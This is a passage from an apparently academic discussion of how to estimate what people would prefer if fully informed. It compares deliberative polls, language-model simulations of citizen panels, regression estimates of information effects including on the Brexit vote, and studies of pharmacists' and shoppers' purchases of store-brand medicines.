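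Participants did learn, since their scores on a six-question quiz rose while the control group's barely changed. But those who improved most on the quiz were no more likely to change their opinions in a particular direction. Earlier studies of deliberative polls had found that learning mattered, so Sanders also tried the measures those studies had used and got much the same result. But the quiz is a weak test of whether learning explains the changes in opinion. A participant could have changed her mind after learning what happens to rejected asylum seekers without answering one more quiz question correctly. People with different values can also move in opposite directions after learning the same facts, which can leave no overall relationship between learning and opinion.

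The quality of discussion didn't explain the changes either. Sanders measured quality by participants' own ratings, because the project could afford to analyse the recordings of only seven groups. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) studies discussion more directly by annotating transcripts from three later events and linking features of each group's discussion to changes in its members' opinions.

To test for conformity, Sanders checked whether people moved towards the average opinion in their small group. They did so on only one of eight measures, the seriousness of immigration, and only if they had started above the average. Even if this kind of conformity were common, it would be a poor explanation for a shift in the whole sample, because a group's average stays the same if everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards it. To shift the whole sample, social pressure has to favour one side,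 for example by making people reluctant to criticise immigration in front of foreigners, and Sanders's test could have missed that. The August interviews provide some evidence against such pressure, because participants were back at home by then and their attitudes to immigrants had become even slightly more favourable.

Finally, Sanders asked participants how much the documents, experts, politicians and informal conversations had helped clarify their thinking. People who valued the conversations became slightly more favourable to immigrants, and those who valued the experts became more satisfied with EU democracy. Across all the explanations he tested among participants, only four effects were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce.

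The change in attitudes to the EU is particularly hard to attribute to information, because the EU was not one of the event's two subjects. Participants spent three days with people from other member states at an event that the European Community paid for. Some may have learned something that would matter to any voter, such as how similar other Europeans' concerns were to their own, but others may simply have enjoyed the trip. An earlier EU-wide poll about Turkey's possible membership had no such effect on attitudes to the EU, so an evaluator can't assume that any European who became well informed would change their attitudes in the same way.

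### Separating discussion from the rest

The Europolis scores had already risen by the time participants arrived in Brussels. On the four measures of immigration and climate attitudes, 53% to 63% of the rise from April to the end of the event came before the first discussion. The briefing materials and the prospect of taking part may explain this, but nobody questioned the control group in May, so the European election campaign can't be ruled out as another cause.

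Cynthia Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues separated the effect of discussion from that of preparation in an experiment published in 2010. Participants in a deliberative poll around New Haven, Connecticut, considered whether to expand the regional airport, a familiar controversy, and whether towns should share tax revenue, which few people had thought about. A random half discussed the airport first, and the other half began with revenue sharing. Halfway through, everyone had had the same preparation, but each group had discussed only one of the questions. Comparing the groups at that point shows what the discussions added.

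The sessions had a clear effect on opinions about revenue sharing and much less on opinions about the airport. We would expect this if discussion works by informing people, since they already knew the arguments about the airport. But people may also give in to social pressure more easily on a subject they have never thought about. The experiment shows that the sessions themselves can change opinions, but not whether the arguments or social pressure caused the change.

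Evidence from chatbots suggests that arguments cause some of the opinion change in deliberative polls. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) asked 4,088 Americans for their views on policy proposals from four earlier deliberative polls. Most of them then discussed the proposals with one of six chatbots for about ten minutes, while a control group discussed travel. Across the proposals, the average changes in opinion after the policy conversations were positively correlated with those in the original polls. The travel conversations showed no such pattern. Since the chatbot users did not meet in small groups, gather at a hotel or appear before television cameras, the correlation probably reflects arguments that both the chatbots and the polls presented.

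The chatbots, however, left the average gap between Democrats and Republicans about the same, while the original polls had narrowed it by 0.31 points on a 0–10 scale. Perhaps the gap narrows only when people meet their opponents. The narrowing belongs in an informed preference if it comes from learning why the other side disagrees, which is relevant information about a policy, but not if it comes from wanting to please a pleasant stranger.

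### Whether the changes last

Two months after Europolis, participants had kept 58% of their rise in support for climate policy and 51% of their rise in concern about immigration, but almost all of their rise in concern about climate change. Sanders describes the fading as moderate. Only the attitude to immigrants had moved further from where it started.

An opinion can fade because the person has forgotten the facts behind it. The answer from the end of the event is then the better measure of an informed preference, because by August the person is partly uninformed again. An opinion can also fade because the excitement of the event has worn off, which would make the August answer better. Sanders's surveys can't distinguish these explanations. Researchers could test them by reminding a random half of the participants of the main facts before the last interview. If the reminder brought the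 earlier opinion back, forgetting would be the more likely cause.

### Who decides what is balanced

*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes deliberative polls as an attempt to show what the whole public would think "under good conditions". Someone has to choose these conditions, including which facts to present. In Manchester, the newspaper *The Independent* drafted the briefing with help from the Kettering Foundation, an American organisation that promotes public discussion. By the time Luskin and colleagues described that event, 18 deliberative polls had been held. Electricity companies had sponsored eight of them, which were about how to meet future energy needs. These companies had an obvious interest in the answers, though their sponsorship doesn't prove that a briefing was biased.

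Even a fair author has to leave things out. The Manchester booklet covered proposals that political leaders were already discussing, and participants questioned politicians from three parties. This is a reasonable way to balance those parties' positions, but it can leave out an option that none of them supports. An accurate briefing can still mislead, because adding one true fact can reverse an answer, as it did with Lonnie's milk.

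Organisers could measure how much the choice of facts matters by asking two teams to write briefings independently and giving each briefing to a random half of the small groups. If support for a policy ended up at 52% in one half and 60% in the other, and the difference was too large to be chance, organisers would have no basis for faulting a prediction of 56%. Without this comparison, a system that predicts the final opinion correctly may only have predicted the effect of one briefing.

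### Simulating a Korean citizens' panel

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can predict opinions after deliberation. They used a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The panel answered before receiving information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day session.

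Jang and colleagues had each of six language models play 498 citizens. They took each citizen's age, sex, province, occupation and party from a real response to the first survey, and chose the responses to match the panel's initial opinions, sex and age. The simulated citizens gave an opinion, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and debated in groups of six for three rounds. At each stage, the researchers compared the share of simulated citizens who favoured resuming construction with the real panel's share, counting only those who took a side.

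| | Before information | After information | After discussion | Final error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 10.1 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 14.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 15.0 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 16.2 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 22.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 28.6 |

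All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, while the real panel favoured resuming it. A guess of 50% would have been off by 9.2 points, closer than any of the models. Someone who knew the panel's first answer and predicted no change would have been off by 2.2 points.

The models also had to infer the starting opinion, so comparing them with the no-change prediction is not entirely fair. In another version, the researchers told each agent which side the real respondent had initially taken, if any. This reduced the final errors to between 5.4 and 16 points, mainly because the agents stuck to the side they had been given. They still did worse than a prediction that the panel's first result would not change.

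The intermediate results show why an evaluator should score the change in opinion as well as the final opinion. After reading the summaries, Qwen's agents were only 2.1 points from the real panel, but their support for resuming construction had fallen by 27.6 points while the panel's had risen by 2.3. Claude Haiku started closest to the panel and then moved 16.7 points in the wrong direction. The two summaries were almost equal in length, yet they shifted most of the models strongly towards one side.

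The discussion also worked differently from a real one. When each agent saw only its own earlier statements, the final shares were within 9 points of those after a debate. Agents were also less likely to be persuaded by an argument if it came from a peer. An argument against their position persuaded 74.5% of GPT-6-sol's agents when it had no named source, but 18.1% when the researchers attributed it to another participant.

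All six models had learned that the real panel recommended resuming construction, so they could have copied the answer. Giving the plant a fictional name did not bring any model more than two points closer to the panel. The simulation left out most of what the panel experienced, including the experts and moderators. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning modes, so models that reason before answering might do better.

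The ratio between the two sides stayed roughly stable, but the share of panel members who were undecided fell from 35.8% to 3.3%. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming construction rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting it rose from about 28% to 39%. Predicting which side each undecided person would choose is harder and more useful than predicting the ratio. Jang and colleagues could not score such predictions because the organisers did not release individual answers from the later surveys.

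### Simulating American voters

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, ran a similar test with America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 registered voters. They described each voter to a language model by 13 characteristics, such as party, age and income, and asked it to answer as that person. They then asked again with balanced briefing material in the prompt, without showing the model its first answer. They tested GPT-5.1 on all 526 voters and 72 questions, and four other models on smaller sets.

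The clearest failures were on five questions about political opponents, such as whether "those people" are thinking clearly. Higher scores on a 0–10 scale mostly meant more hostility.

| | Average change | Difference from the real change |
|---|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | 1.15 |
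| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | 1.21 |

A prediction of no change would have been off by 0.21 points, slightly less than the best model's error. GPT-5.1 did better on questions about policy than on questions about opponents. Its answers moved in the opposite direction to the real participants' answers on 12 of the 47 policy questions and four of the five questions about opponents.

Wali and Tayyab conclude that the models rely on stereotypes of how partisans behave instead of working through the information. One of their checks suggests that the models also respond simply to having a longer prompt. When they replaced the briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, the scores for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini fell by 0.75 points, more than three times the change that the whole event produced in people. The before-and-after difference therefore mixes this effect with the response to the briefing.

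The comparison with people is also uneven. The real participants read the briefing, met their opponents in small groups and questioned competing experts. In the main test, the models got only the briefing. If hostility fell because participants met their opponents, a perfect simulation of someone who only read the briefing might show no reduction, and this test would count it as a failure.

Unlike the Korean poll, America in One Room has published answers from the same individuals before and after the event. Wali and Tayyab used them to compare each voter with a GPT-5.1 simulation of that voter. When both changed their answer to a question about opponents, they moved in opposite directions 52.6% of the time, averaged across voters. GPT-5.1 was therefore no better than a coin toss at predicting which way an individual would move. The retest ceiling limits this score too, and asking a control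 group the same questions twice would show by how much.

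## Statistical estimates of what informed voters would prefer

A deliberative poll can inform only a few hundred people about one or two subjects. Ordinary opinion surveys question thousands of people about many subjects, and some of those people already know far more about politics than others. In the 1990s several American political scientists used these differences in knowledge to estimate what the whole public would want if it were well informed, without giving anyone new facts. They compared the opinions of more and less knowledgeable people from similar backgrounds, and treated the difference as the effect of knowledge.

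### How the method works

Larry Bartels applied the method to presidential votes in 1996. Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter used a similar one in a book published the same year, and Scott Althaus later extended it to policy opinions. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen (2023), in *As We Like It*, break the procedure into four steps:

1. Score how much each survey respondent knows about politics.
2. Fit a regression, a formula that predicts each person's opinion from their knowledge and background.
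3. Set everyone's knowledge to the maximum, leave their backgrounds unchanged, and use the formula to predict their opinions again.
4. Compare the new predictions with the opinions people actually gave. Researchers call the difference an information effect.

The knowledge score usually comes from a short quiz about politicians, parties and institutions. *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (Althaus, 2003) tabulates Americans' answers to 18 such questions in 1992. Only 57% could say which of the two main parties was more conservative. The best-informed quarter averaged 15.6 correct answers, and the worst-informed quarter 2.5. Bartels instead used interviewers' impressions of respondents' knowledge. According to a set of reading notes, *bartels 1996 uninformed votes* (2007), he converted their ratings from "very low" to "very high" into scores from 0.05 to 0.95.

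With one background characteristic, we can write the regression as

p = F(a + bK + cX + dKX)

Here p is the probability that a person supports a policy, K is their knowledge from 0 to 1, and X is the characteristic, such as living in the country. F is a curve that keeps p between 0 and 1, and the researcher estimates a, b, c and d from the survey. The last term lets the effect of knowledge differ between groups, which Bartels thought likely. In a passage quoted in *bartles 1996 uninformed votes* (2008), he calls it unduly restrictive to assume that information affects all voters in much the same way, since it may make some more Republican and others more Democratic.

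Suppose a survey asks 500 city residents and 500 country residents about a proposed road toll. To keep the arithmetic simple, replace the curve F with a straight line, and let X be 0 in the city and 1 in the country. The regression gives

p = 0.30 + 0.50K + 0.15X − 0.70KX

In the city, support rises from 30% among people who got every quiz question wrong to 80% among those who got them all right. In the country, it falls from 45% to 25%.

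| | Average knowledge score | Support now | Predicted support with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 0.50 | 55% | 80% |
| Country | 0.25 | 40% | 25% |
| Everyone | 0.375 | 47.5% | 52.5% |

Support for the toll rises 5 points, to a majority. Individual opinions change much more, by 25 points in the city and 15 in the country, but in opposite directions, so the changes mostly cancel out.

Ahlstrom-Vij (2022) points out in *The case for modelled democracy* that the method doesn't simply adopt the views of the best-informed people. If 80% of the people with full marks lived in the city, 69% of them would support the toll. But the method would predict only 52.5% support among the public, because half of the public lives in the country.

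### Results for votes and policies

Bartels estimated that in the six US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, incumbents did on average almost five percentage points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better. Each election would have had the same winner. But Bartels says in *How smart is the American voter?* that individuals' actual choices fell about halfway between fully informed choices and coin flips.

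Effects on policy opinions were larger. *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (Althaus, 1998) analysed national surveys from 1988 and 1992 and found that the public could appear more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would if everyone were equally well informed. In Althaus's 2003 book, as summarised by Ahlstrom-Vij, full information changed overall public support for a policy by 6.5 points on average, and individuals' probability of supporting it by 12.8 points. The majority or most popular view often changed, and on governance questions the collective preference changed in nearly half of cases. Informed opinion was less conservative on the environment and equal rights, but more conservative on morality and the proper limits of government.

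If these estimates are right, individual mistakes only partly cancel out, and a prediction of no change would miss the public's informed opinion by 6.5 points on average.

Information can matter more when voters have more than two parties to choose from. André Blais and colleagues found that if voters had been informed, the outcome of one of six Canadian elections would probably have changed, and Henrik Oscarsson found the same for two of six Swedish elections. In one Danish election, doubling voters' knowledge would have almost doubled support for the Conservatives.

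### Whether knowledge causes the difference

The main objection to these estimates is that nobody assigns political knowledge at random. People who follow politics may also differ from their neighbours in curiosity, personality or upbringing, and the survey may not have recorded these traits. In the toll example, city residents with full marks may worry more about air pollution, and may have done so long before they knew anything about politics, so they would support the toll anyway. When the researcher sets a less knowledgeable neighbour's score to the maximum, the regression in effect gives that neighbour the same worry about pollution, so it predicts the opinion of a different sort of person rather than what the neighbour would think with more facts.

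Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people who are alike in more ways, or by following the same people as their knowledge changes. Matthew Levendusky's *Rethinking the Role of Political Information* (2011) found that stronger designs produce smaller estimates of information's effects. The blog post *What People Know isn't as Important as We Thought* (2011) presents his study as a challenge to the conventional wisdom.

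Another critic reran Bartels's model on the five presidential elections from 1992 to 2008. The model had fitted people's votes better when it included knowledge, and Bartels took this as evidence of information effects. The critic replaced knowledge with the number of adults in the respondent's household, which should have little to do with voting, and the fit still improved significantly in three elections. A better fit is therefore weak evidence that information changes votes. The critic concluded that the predicted shifts most likely reflect the psychological traits of informed people.

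### Several estimates of one referendum

The philosopher Ahlstrom-Vij suggests using such models in elections. Under his "modelled democracy", citizens would report their preferences and take a knowledge quiz, and the model's estimate of their informed preferences would decide the result. He argues that someone who backs a policy because of a false belief hasn't expressed what they really prefer, which is why they regret their choice when they discover the mistake.

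David Estlund, another philosopher, had objected to a related method that used education as a sign of knowledge, because educated people might share some unknown bias. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that naming a missing variable gives researchers a reason to build a better model. Unless critics can name one, he argues, they are demanding certainty that nothing is missing, a standard no existing electoral system could meet either.

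This answers a vague suspicion well, but critics can name specific variables, and one of them makes a large difference to his own results. The table shows five estimates, all from the same 2017 survey, of how Britain would have voted in its 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union if voters had been fully informed.

| Study | Characteristics held constant | Informed vote for Remain | Shift towards Remain, in points |
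|---|---|---|---|
| Ahlstrom-Vij | Demographics | 55.7% | 6.3 |
| Ahlstrom-Vij | Demographics, party and union membership | 54.5% | 5.1 |
| Ahlstrom-Vij | The same, plus authoritarianism | 51.9% | 2.5 |
| Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen | Demographics | 58.7% | 10.6 |
| Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen | Demographics and party | 57.8% | 9.7 |

Every model predicts that a majority of informed voters would choose Remain, although 51.9% of actual voters chose Leave. The largest predicted shift toward Remain is more than four times the smallest. An evaluator could therefore judge a prediction of 52% for Remain to be almost exactly right or nearly seven points too low, depending on the model.

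The authoritarianism scale consists of three questions, about traditional British values, the death penalty and stiffer sentences. Adding it to the second model halves the estimated effect. If an authoritarian disposition makes people both less likely to learn about politics and more likely to vote Leave, it is a confounder, and the researcher should hold it constant. But if learning about politics makes people less authoritarian and so less likely to vote Leave, the disposition is a mediator: knowledge affects the vote partly through it, and holding it constant hides that part of the effect. Ahlstrom-Vij prefers to leave the scale out, because being well informed early in life may influence whether such a disposition develops. The disposition may be both a confounder and a mediator, and a survey taken at one time can't show how much each role contributes.

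The right choice also depends on which informed preference we want to estimate. If we want to predict how a Leave voter would vote after learning a list of facts next week, we should probably hold authoritarianism constant, because a week of reading is unlikely to undo a disposition formed in childhood. Not controlling for it comes closer to estimating how that voter would have voted after a lifetime of following politics. The voter might then have had different values, as David might if he had grown up listening to music.

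Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen adjusted more carefully for recorded traits. They estimated each respondent's chance of being fully informed from gender, age, income and education, then weighted the respondents so that the informed quarter resembled the rest in these respects. But weighting can't balance unrecorded traits. Ahlstrom-Vij's earlier study had measured the shift from the votes in the survey, where Remain had 49.4%. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen measured it from the actual referendum result, so any remaining difference between the survey's respondents and the electorate counts as an effect of information. In a later article using another survey, Ahlstrom-Vij estimated a shift of 4.3 points.

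### Facts that a general quiz misses

Even if knowledge causes the difference, the quiz may be testing the wrong knowledge. The political scientist Arthur Lupia calls such quizzes elitist, because academics and journalists choose questions that matter to them, and a voter can choose well without knowing the answers. Ahlstrom-Vij (2023), in *Political Knowledge*, replies that the quiz works like a medical test, which detects a disease from signs that needn't cause it. For example, people who follow British politics usually know that the Liberal Democrats favour proportional representation, even though knowing this doesn't make anyone a competent voter. He adds that people who know a lot about one area of politics tend to know a lot about others.

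This is a reasonable defence of the quiz as a way to find informed people, but it makes it harder to say what the regression estimates. If the questions are only signs of knowledge, we can't infer from full marks which facts people are assumed to have learned. In the toll example, those facts could include how much the toll would reduce traffic, who would pay most, or neither. The information set I, which an evaluator should write down in advance, remains unspecified.

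Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, combined survey analysis with experiments in which randomly chosen respondents received facts about a policy. He studied facts such as whether crime was rising or falling and how much of the federal budget went to foreign aid. Specific facts like these significantly influenced people's political judgments, and measures of general political knowledge did not adequately capture the effect. In the experiments, personality and upbringing can't explain the differences between the groups, because random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured.

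Missing specific facts had the greatest effect on people with the most general knowledge. This is a problem for the regression, which treats people with full marks as informed and uses their opinions to predict everyone else's. Suppose city residents with full marks wrongly believe that the toll would pay for better buses, and their support would fall from 80% to 60% if they learned the truth. The regression would still predict 80% support in an informed city. A survey that first told people the toll would not pay for better buses would reveal the error.

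The philosopher Michael Hannon argues that knowledgeable people are more prone to motivated reasoning, handling evidence in ways that protect the views they already hold. If so, giving them more facts might change little. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that some dogmatism is useful where false claims are common, because it protects what people already know. Gilens's results suggest that knowledgeable people do respond to plain facts about a policy, and that their general knowledge helps them do so. But they may be less open to facts that threaten their party or group.

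### Comparing regression with a deliberative poll

If both methods are imperfect, one way to check them is to compare their results. Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, applied both to the same sample of people, using the regression method of Bartels, Delli Carpini and Keeter, and Althaus for one set of estimates and the opinions people gave at the end of a deliberative poll for the other.

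The two sets of estimates were broadly similar across a range of prominent policy areas. In both, political awareness strongly affected individuals' opinions, but these effects largely cancelled out, so the public's overall opinion changed only modestly. On a significant minority of issues, however, collective opinion shifted substantially. Sturgis concluded that the agreement gives some support to the validity and reliability of both methods.

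Agreement between the deliberative poll and the regression is evidence for both estimates, because the methods have different weaknesses. A deliberative poll compares people with themselves, so differences in upbringing between knowledgeable and ignorant people can't produce its shift. The regression uses answers given before the event, so friendly conversations in the hotel can't produce its shift. If upbringing badly distorted the regression and the hotel conversations badly distorted the poll, we would expect the two estimates to match only by coincidence.

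But agreement can't reveal an error that both methods share. We can write the two estimates as

shift in the regression = effect of information + shared error + the regression's own error

shift in the poll = effect of information + shared error + the poll's own error

Suppose both methods show a 7-point rise in support for immigration. Information could account for all 7 points, or for only 2 if the methods share an error of 5 points. Social background could produce such an error. People who do well on political quizzes tend to be educated and well off, and the people who write briefings and answer questions as experts probably are too. If such people find one view more respectable, knowledgeable survey respondents may already hold it and poll participants may pick it up, even if neither group holds it because of the facts.

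The deliberative poll may also be a poor check on whether the regression measures the effect of information. At Europolis, Sanders could not trace the shift in opinion to what participants had learned. If opinions at a poll shift mainly for reasons other than learning, a regression that matches the shift has predicted the effect of attending the event. Althaus also objects that a few days of good information can't supply the habits of thought and background knowledge that well-informed people have built up over years. On his view, the regression and the poll estimate the preferences of differently informed publics, and it isn't obvious that their results should match.

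The agreement between methods is also weaker evidence when the shifts are small. If information hardly changes the public's overall opinion on an issue, two methods that both predict almost no change will agree with each other, but they will also agree with a guess that nothing changes. The best test is therefore the minority of issues where opinion shifts substantially.

Even there, as with Lonnie's milk, matching totals can hide disagreement about individuals. In the toll example, the regression predicts that support will rise by 25 points in the city and fall by 15 in the country. If a deliberative poll raised support by 5 points in both places, the two methods would give exactly the same overall shift but opposite results for whether a typical country resident would become more or less likely to support the toll.

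A third method with different weaknesses would make the agreement easier to interpret. Before a deliberative poll, researchers could send the briefing's main facts to a random half of a separate sample, then ask everyone in that sample the same policy questions. Chance would decide who received the facts, and people would answer at home without meeting a moderator, so if all three methods showed a 7-point rise, neither upbringing nor group pressure would be a likely explanation. The choice of facts could still explain the rise, because the facts would come from the same briefing.

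## Pharmacists' purchases as a guide to what informed shoppers would buy

Economists have similarly compared informed and uninformed people using their purchases instead of their votes. In 2013 the American pharmacy chain CVS sold 100 tablets of Bayer aspirin for $6.29 and 100 tablets of its own aspirin for $1.99. Both had the same active ingredient, dosage and directions. Some people who pay the extra $4.30 may have a good reason, while others may wrongly believe that Bayer's works better. Pharmacists know what is in both bottles, so researchers use pharmacists' own purchases to estimate what similar shoppers would buy if they knew too.

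### What pharmacists buy for themselves

*Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) uses records from Nielsen's Homescan panel, a group of American households that scan the barcodes of the packaged goods they buy. The records cover 125,114 households and more than 77 million shopping trips between 2004 and 2011. The researchers also surveyed panel members twice, with about 80,000 respondents each time, and asked about their current or most recent occupation. In the second survey, they asked people to pick from a list the active ingredient in each of five headache remedies, such as Tylenol and Advil. The average respondent got 59% right, nurses 85%, pharmacists 89% and physicians 90%.

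The researchers compared national brands only with store brands that had the same active ingredient, form and strength. National brands made up 26% of the headache pills that the average household bought, but only 8.5% in households where a pharmacist did most of the shopping. The 8.5% figure probably overstates how often pharmacists choose a national brand, because the store brand is sometimes sold out and other family members also shop. Among pharmacists who lived alone, the figure was 5%, based on only 109 purchases by 22 people.

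Pharmacists also differ from other shoppers in ways unrelated to aspirin. They earn more than most, for example, and richer households tend to buy fewer store brands. Bronnenberg and colleagues therefore compared households that had similar incomes and other characteristics and shopped at the same chain, in the same area and at the same time of year. Pharmacists and physicians still bought store brands 15 percentage points more often than people outside health care. Nurses and other health workers bought them 8 points more often.

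Among shoppers in general, those who could name all five active ingredients also bought store brands 19 points more often than those who could name none. This is weaker evidence that knowledge changes purchases than the pharmacists' choices are, because thrifty people may learn the ingredients while looking for a bargain, but few become pharmacists for that reason.

### Do pharmacists want what other shoppers want?

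In the study's model, a shopper buys the national brand when

extra value the shopper expects from the national brand ≥ extra price

Bronnenberg and colleagues assume that experts correctly judge how much more a national brand is worth than the store brand, and that this extra value is the same for everyone else. Suppose a shopper thinks Bayer's aspirin is worth $5 more than the store's, while pharmacists think it is worth $1 more. If Bayer costs $4.30 more, the shopper buys it and the pharmacists buy the store brand. If the pharmacists' figure is also right for the shopper, switching to the store brand would make the shopper $3.30 better off. But if Bayer is worth an extra $5 to this shopper, switching would leave the shopper $0.70 worse off. The purchases are the same in both cases, so the conclusion that the shopper would gain by switching depends on the assumption.

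The researchers couldn't test the assumption directly, but they checked several ways it might fail. Pharmacists might get free samples or staff discounts, but the difference was almost as large (14 points) among shoppers who were not currently working. Pharmacists and physicians might be unusually thrifty, but they were no more likely than others to buy store-brand salt, sugar and baking soda. Health workers also made much the same choices as everyone else between ingredients and between tablets and gelcaps, which suggests their tastes in medicine are not unusual. The studies of informed voters had similar trouble with unrecorded traits, and a check like the one with salt would have helped.

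The most informative check looked only at shoppers who knew all five ingredients and agreed as strongly as possible that store brands are just as safe. In this group, pharmacists and physicians bought store brands only 3 percentage points more often than other shoppers, a difference that could easily be chance. If pharmacists and physicians had a dislike of national brands that other shoppers don't share, we would expect it to show here too. However, strong faith in store brands may partly result from buying them, so the laypeople in this group may always have liked them.

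Pharmacists could still differ from other shoppers in how much they value packaging. Someone with arthritis, for example, may pay more for a bottle that opens easily. Bronnenberg and colleagues argue that any remaining differences in taste probably make their estimate too low, because physicians, if anything, care more than most people about the quality of medicine. Their argument is reasonable for quality but doesn't cover packaging.

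A familiar brand can also reassure people, and earlier experiments found that a painkiller's brand can have a placebo effect. Suppose a woman's headaches go away faster with Bayer because she believes in it, and she would lose both the belief and the benefit if she learned that the store's aspirin was the same. Once informed, she would buy the store's aspirin, so a system that predicted this would be right about her informed preference, but her headaches would last longer. If her informed self were asked what her uninformed self should buy, she might well say Bayer. As in the earlier detective novel example, what someone would choose for herself can differ from what she would advise for someone who doesn't know the facts.

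### Chefs, sugar and cereal

Chefs were the informed shoppers for food. Store brands made up 77% of the salt, sugar and baking soda that chefs bought, compared with 60% for the average household. The difference was 12 percentage points after the same adjustments as before. Price alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because store brands of these staples cost on average 92% as much as national brands, compared with 40% for headache remedies.

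Chefs also bought store-brand headache remedies 11 percentage points more often than similar shoppers, although their work doesn't teach them about acetaminophen. Bronnenberg and colleagues suggest that some of the chefs' knowledge carries over from one kind of product to another. But chefs may be less impressed by brands in general, in which case part of the difference in sugar purchases would not come from knowing about sugar.

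The researchers then extended the comparison to 50 kinds of health product and 241 kinds of food and drink. Pharmacists and physicians bought more store brands than similar shoppers in 34 of the 50 health categories, and other health workers did so in 43. On average, being a pharmacist or physician reduced the chance of buying the national brand by about a quarter. The differences were larger for medicines than for products such as bandages and eye drops. Some medical professionals recommend national brands of contact lens solution because they doubt the quality of store brands, so informed people don't always prefer the cheaper product.

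Chefs bought more store brands than other shoppers in 148 of the 241 food and drink categories and fewer in the other 93. Being a chef reduced the chance of buying a national brand by only 2% on average, and most of the differences in individual categories could have been due to chance. Chefs pay extra for many branded foods, so other shoppers who do the same may not be making a mistake. But they could be buying them for different reasons. A chef might choose a branded soup for its flavour, while someone else chooses it because of an advertisement.

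### Telling shoppers the facts

Researchers can inform ordinary shoppers and watch what they buy, rather than relying on pharmacists as stand-ins. Carrera and Villas-Boas (2023), in *Generic Aversion and Observational Learning in the Over-the-Counter Drug Market*, did this in six northern California supermarkets for four weeks in 2012. They attached labels to the shelf beneath store-brand medicines, including painkillers, and compared sales with those in six similar stores.

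In one store, the researchers used labels comparing the store brand with the national brand. Where possible, they quoted the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) finding that the two were "therapeutically equivalent and bioequivalent". These labels had no detectable effect. The estimated change in the store brand's share of purchases was a rise of 1 percentage point, with a margin of error from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 9.

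Labels in three other stores gave the percentage of the store's customers who bought one version instead of the other. These labels raised the store brand's share by 6 points, more than two-thirds of the effect of putting it on sale. The difference between their effect and the equivalence labels' effect could be due to chance (p = 0.17). If these labels did work better, shoppers may have taken other customers' choices as evidence of quality. That is a sensible way to learn about an unfamiliar product, but a poor way to form an informed preference if the other customers are guessing too, because the same pill would look better in a store where many people happened to buy it.

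The remaining two stores had labels about price. Store-brand purchases rose when the labels described the price difference as a saving, but not when they described it as the extra cost of the national brand. Each wording appeared in only one store, so this is weak evidence that the wording caused the different results.

Shoppers can also fail to recognise identical products from the same brand. Excedrin Extra Strength and Excedrin Migraine have the same formula, but their prices can differ by up to 20%. In *Information Distortion in Label Design in the Over-the-Counter Drug Market*, Evdokimova ran a survey experiment with 1,120 people representative of American shoppers for such medicines. They saw pictures of three drugs at a time and picked the two they thought most similar in effectiveness. In some sets, two drugs had identical formulas but were labelled for different symptoms, and the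 third had a different formula but shared a symptom label with one of them. People matched the symptom labels instead of the formulas 42% of the time. Random choice would produce this mistake only a third of the time, so the labels were misleading people.

Evdokimova gave three other groups different kinds of information:

- A statement on the front of the package that the products were equally effective reduced mistakes by about 22%, both for different symptom labels and for brands and their generic equivalents.
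- A statement that they had the same active ingredients reduced mistakes by about 14% for different symptom labels and 4% for brands and generics.
- A brochure about migraine drugs and their ingredients didn't reduce mistakes and may have increased them.

A 22% reduction would take the error rate from 42% to about 33%. Many people still got the answer wrong when it was printed on the package, perhaps because they didn't read or believe it. The brochure contained more information than either statement, but people had to remember and apply it. Evdokimova suggests its list of different ingredients may also have made those drugs seem more alike.

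Participants in this experiment didn't buy anything, so Evdokimova estimated the information's effect on purchases by putting their new judgments into a model of 2017 sales. The model predicts that the statement about equal effectiveness would save shoppers an average of $1.09 each, after manufacturers had adjusted their prices. But it also puts the average value of a brand name at $36.40, for medicines with an average price below $10. This is hard to believe and makes the model's other dollar figures doubtful too.

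### Whether the two methods agree

| Comparison | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists and physicians against similar shoppers (Bronnenberg and colleagues) | Purchases of headache remedies | Store-brand share 15 points higher |
| Labels about equivalence (Carrera and Villas-Boas) | Purchases of several kinds of medicine | 1 point higher, not distinguishable from zero |
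| Labels about other customers' purchases (Carrera and Villas-Boas) | Purchases of several kinds of medicine | 6 points higher |
| Statement of equal effectiveness (Evdokimova) | Judgments of similarity | About 22% fewer mistakes |

The methods' results mostly show that clear information moved people towards treating identical drugs as identical, as pharmacists do, but they differ on how much it changed purchases. A system's prediction that many Bayer buyers would switch if informed would be judged right against pharmacists' purchases but wrong against those of shoppers who saw the equivalence labels.

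One explanation is that a label is a weak way to inform someone. A pharmacist has years of training, knows how regulators test drugs and can judge whether to trust a claim on a shelf label. Bronnenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates reflect all of this expertise and can't separate it from knowledge of particular facts. The information set is therefore vague, as it was for the political quizzes. The label experiment specified the information exactly, but shoppers may not have absorbed it.

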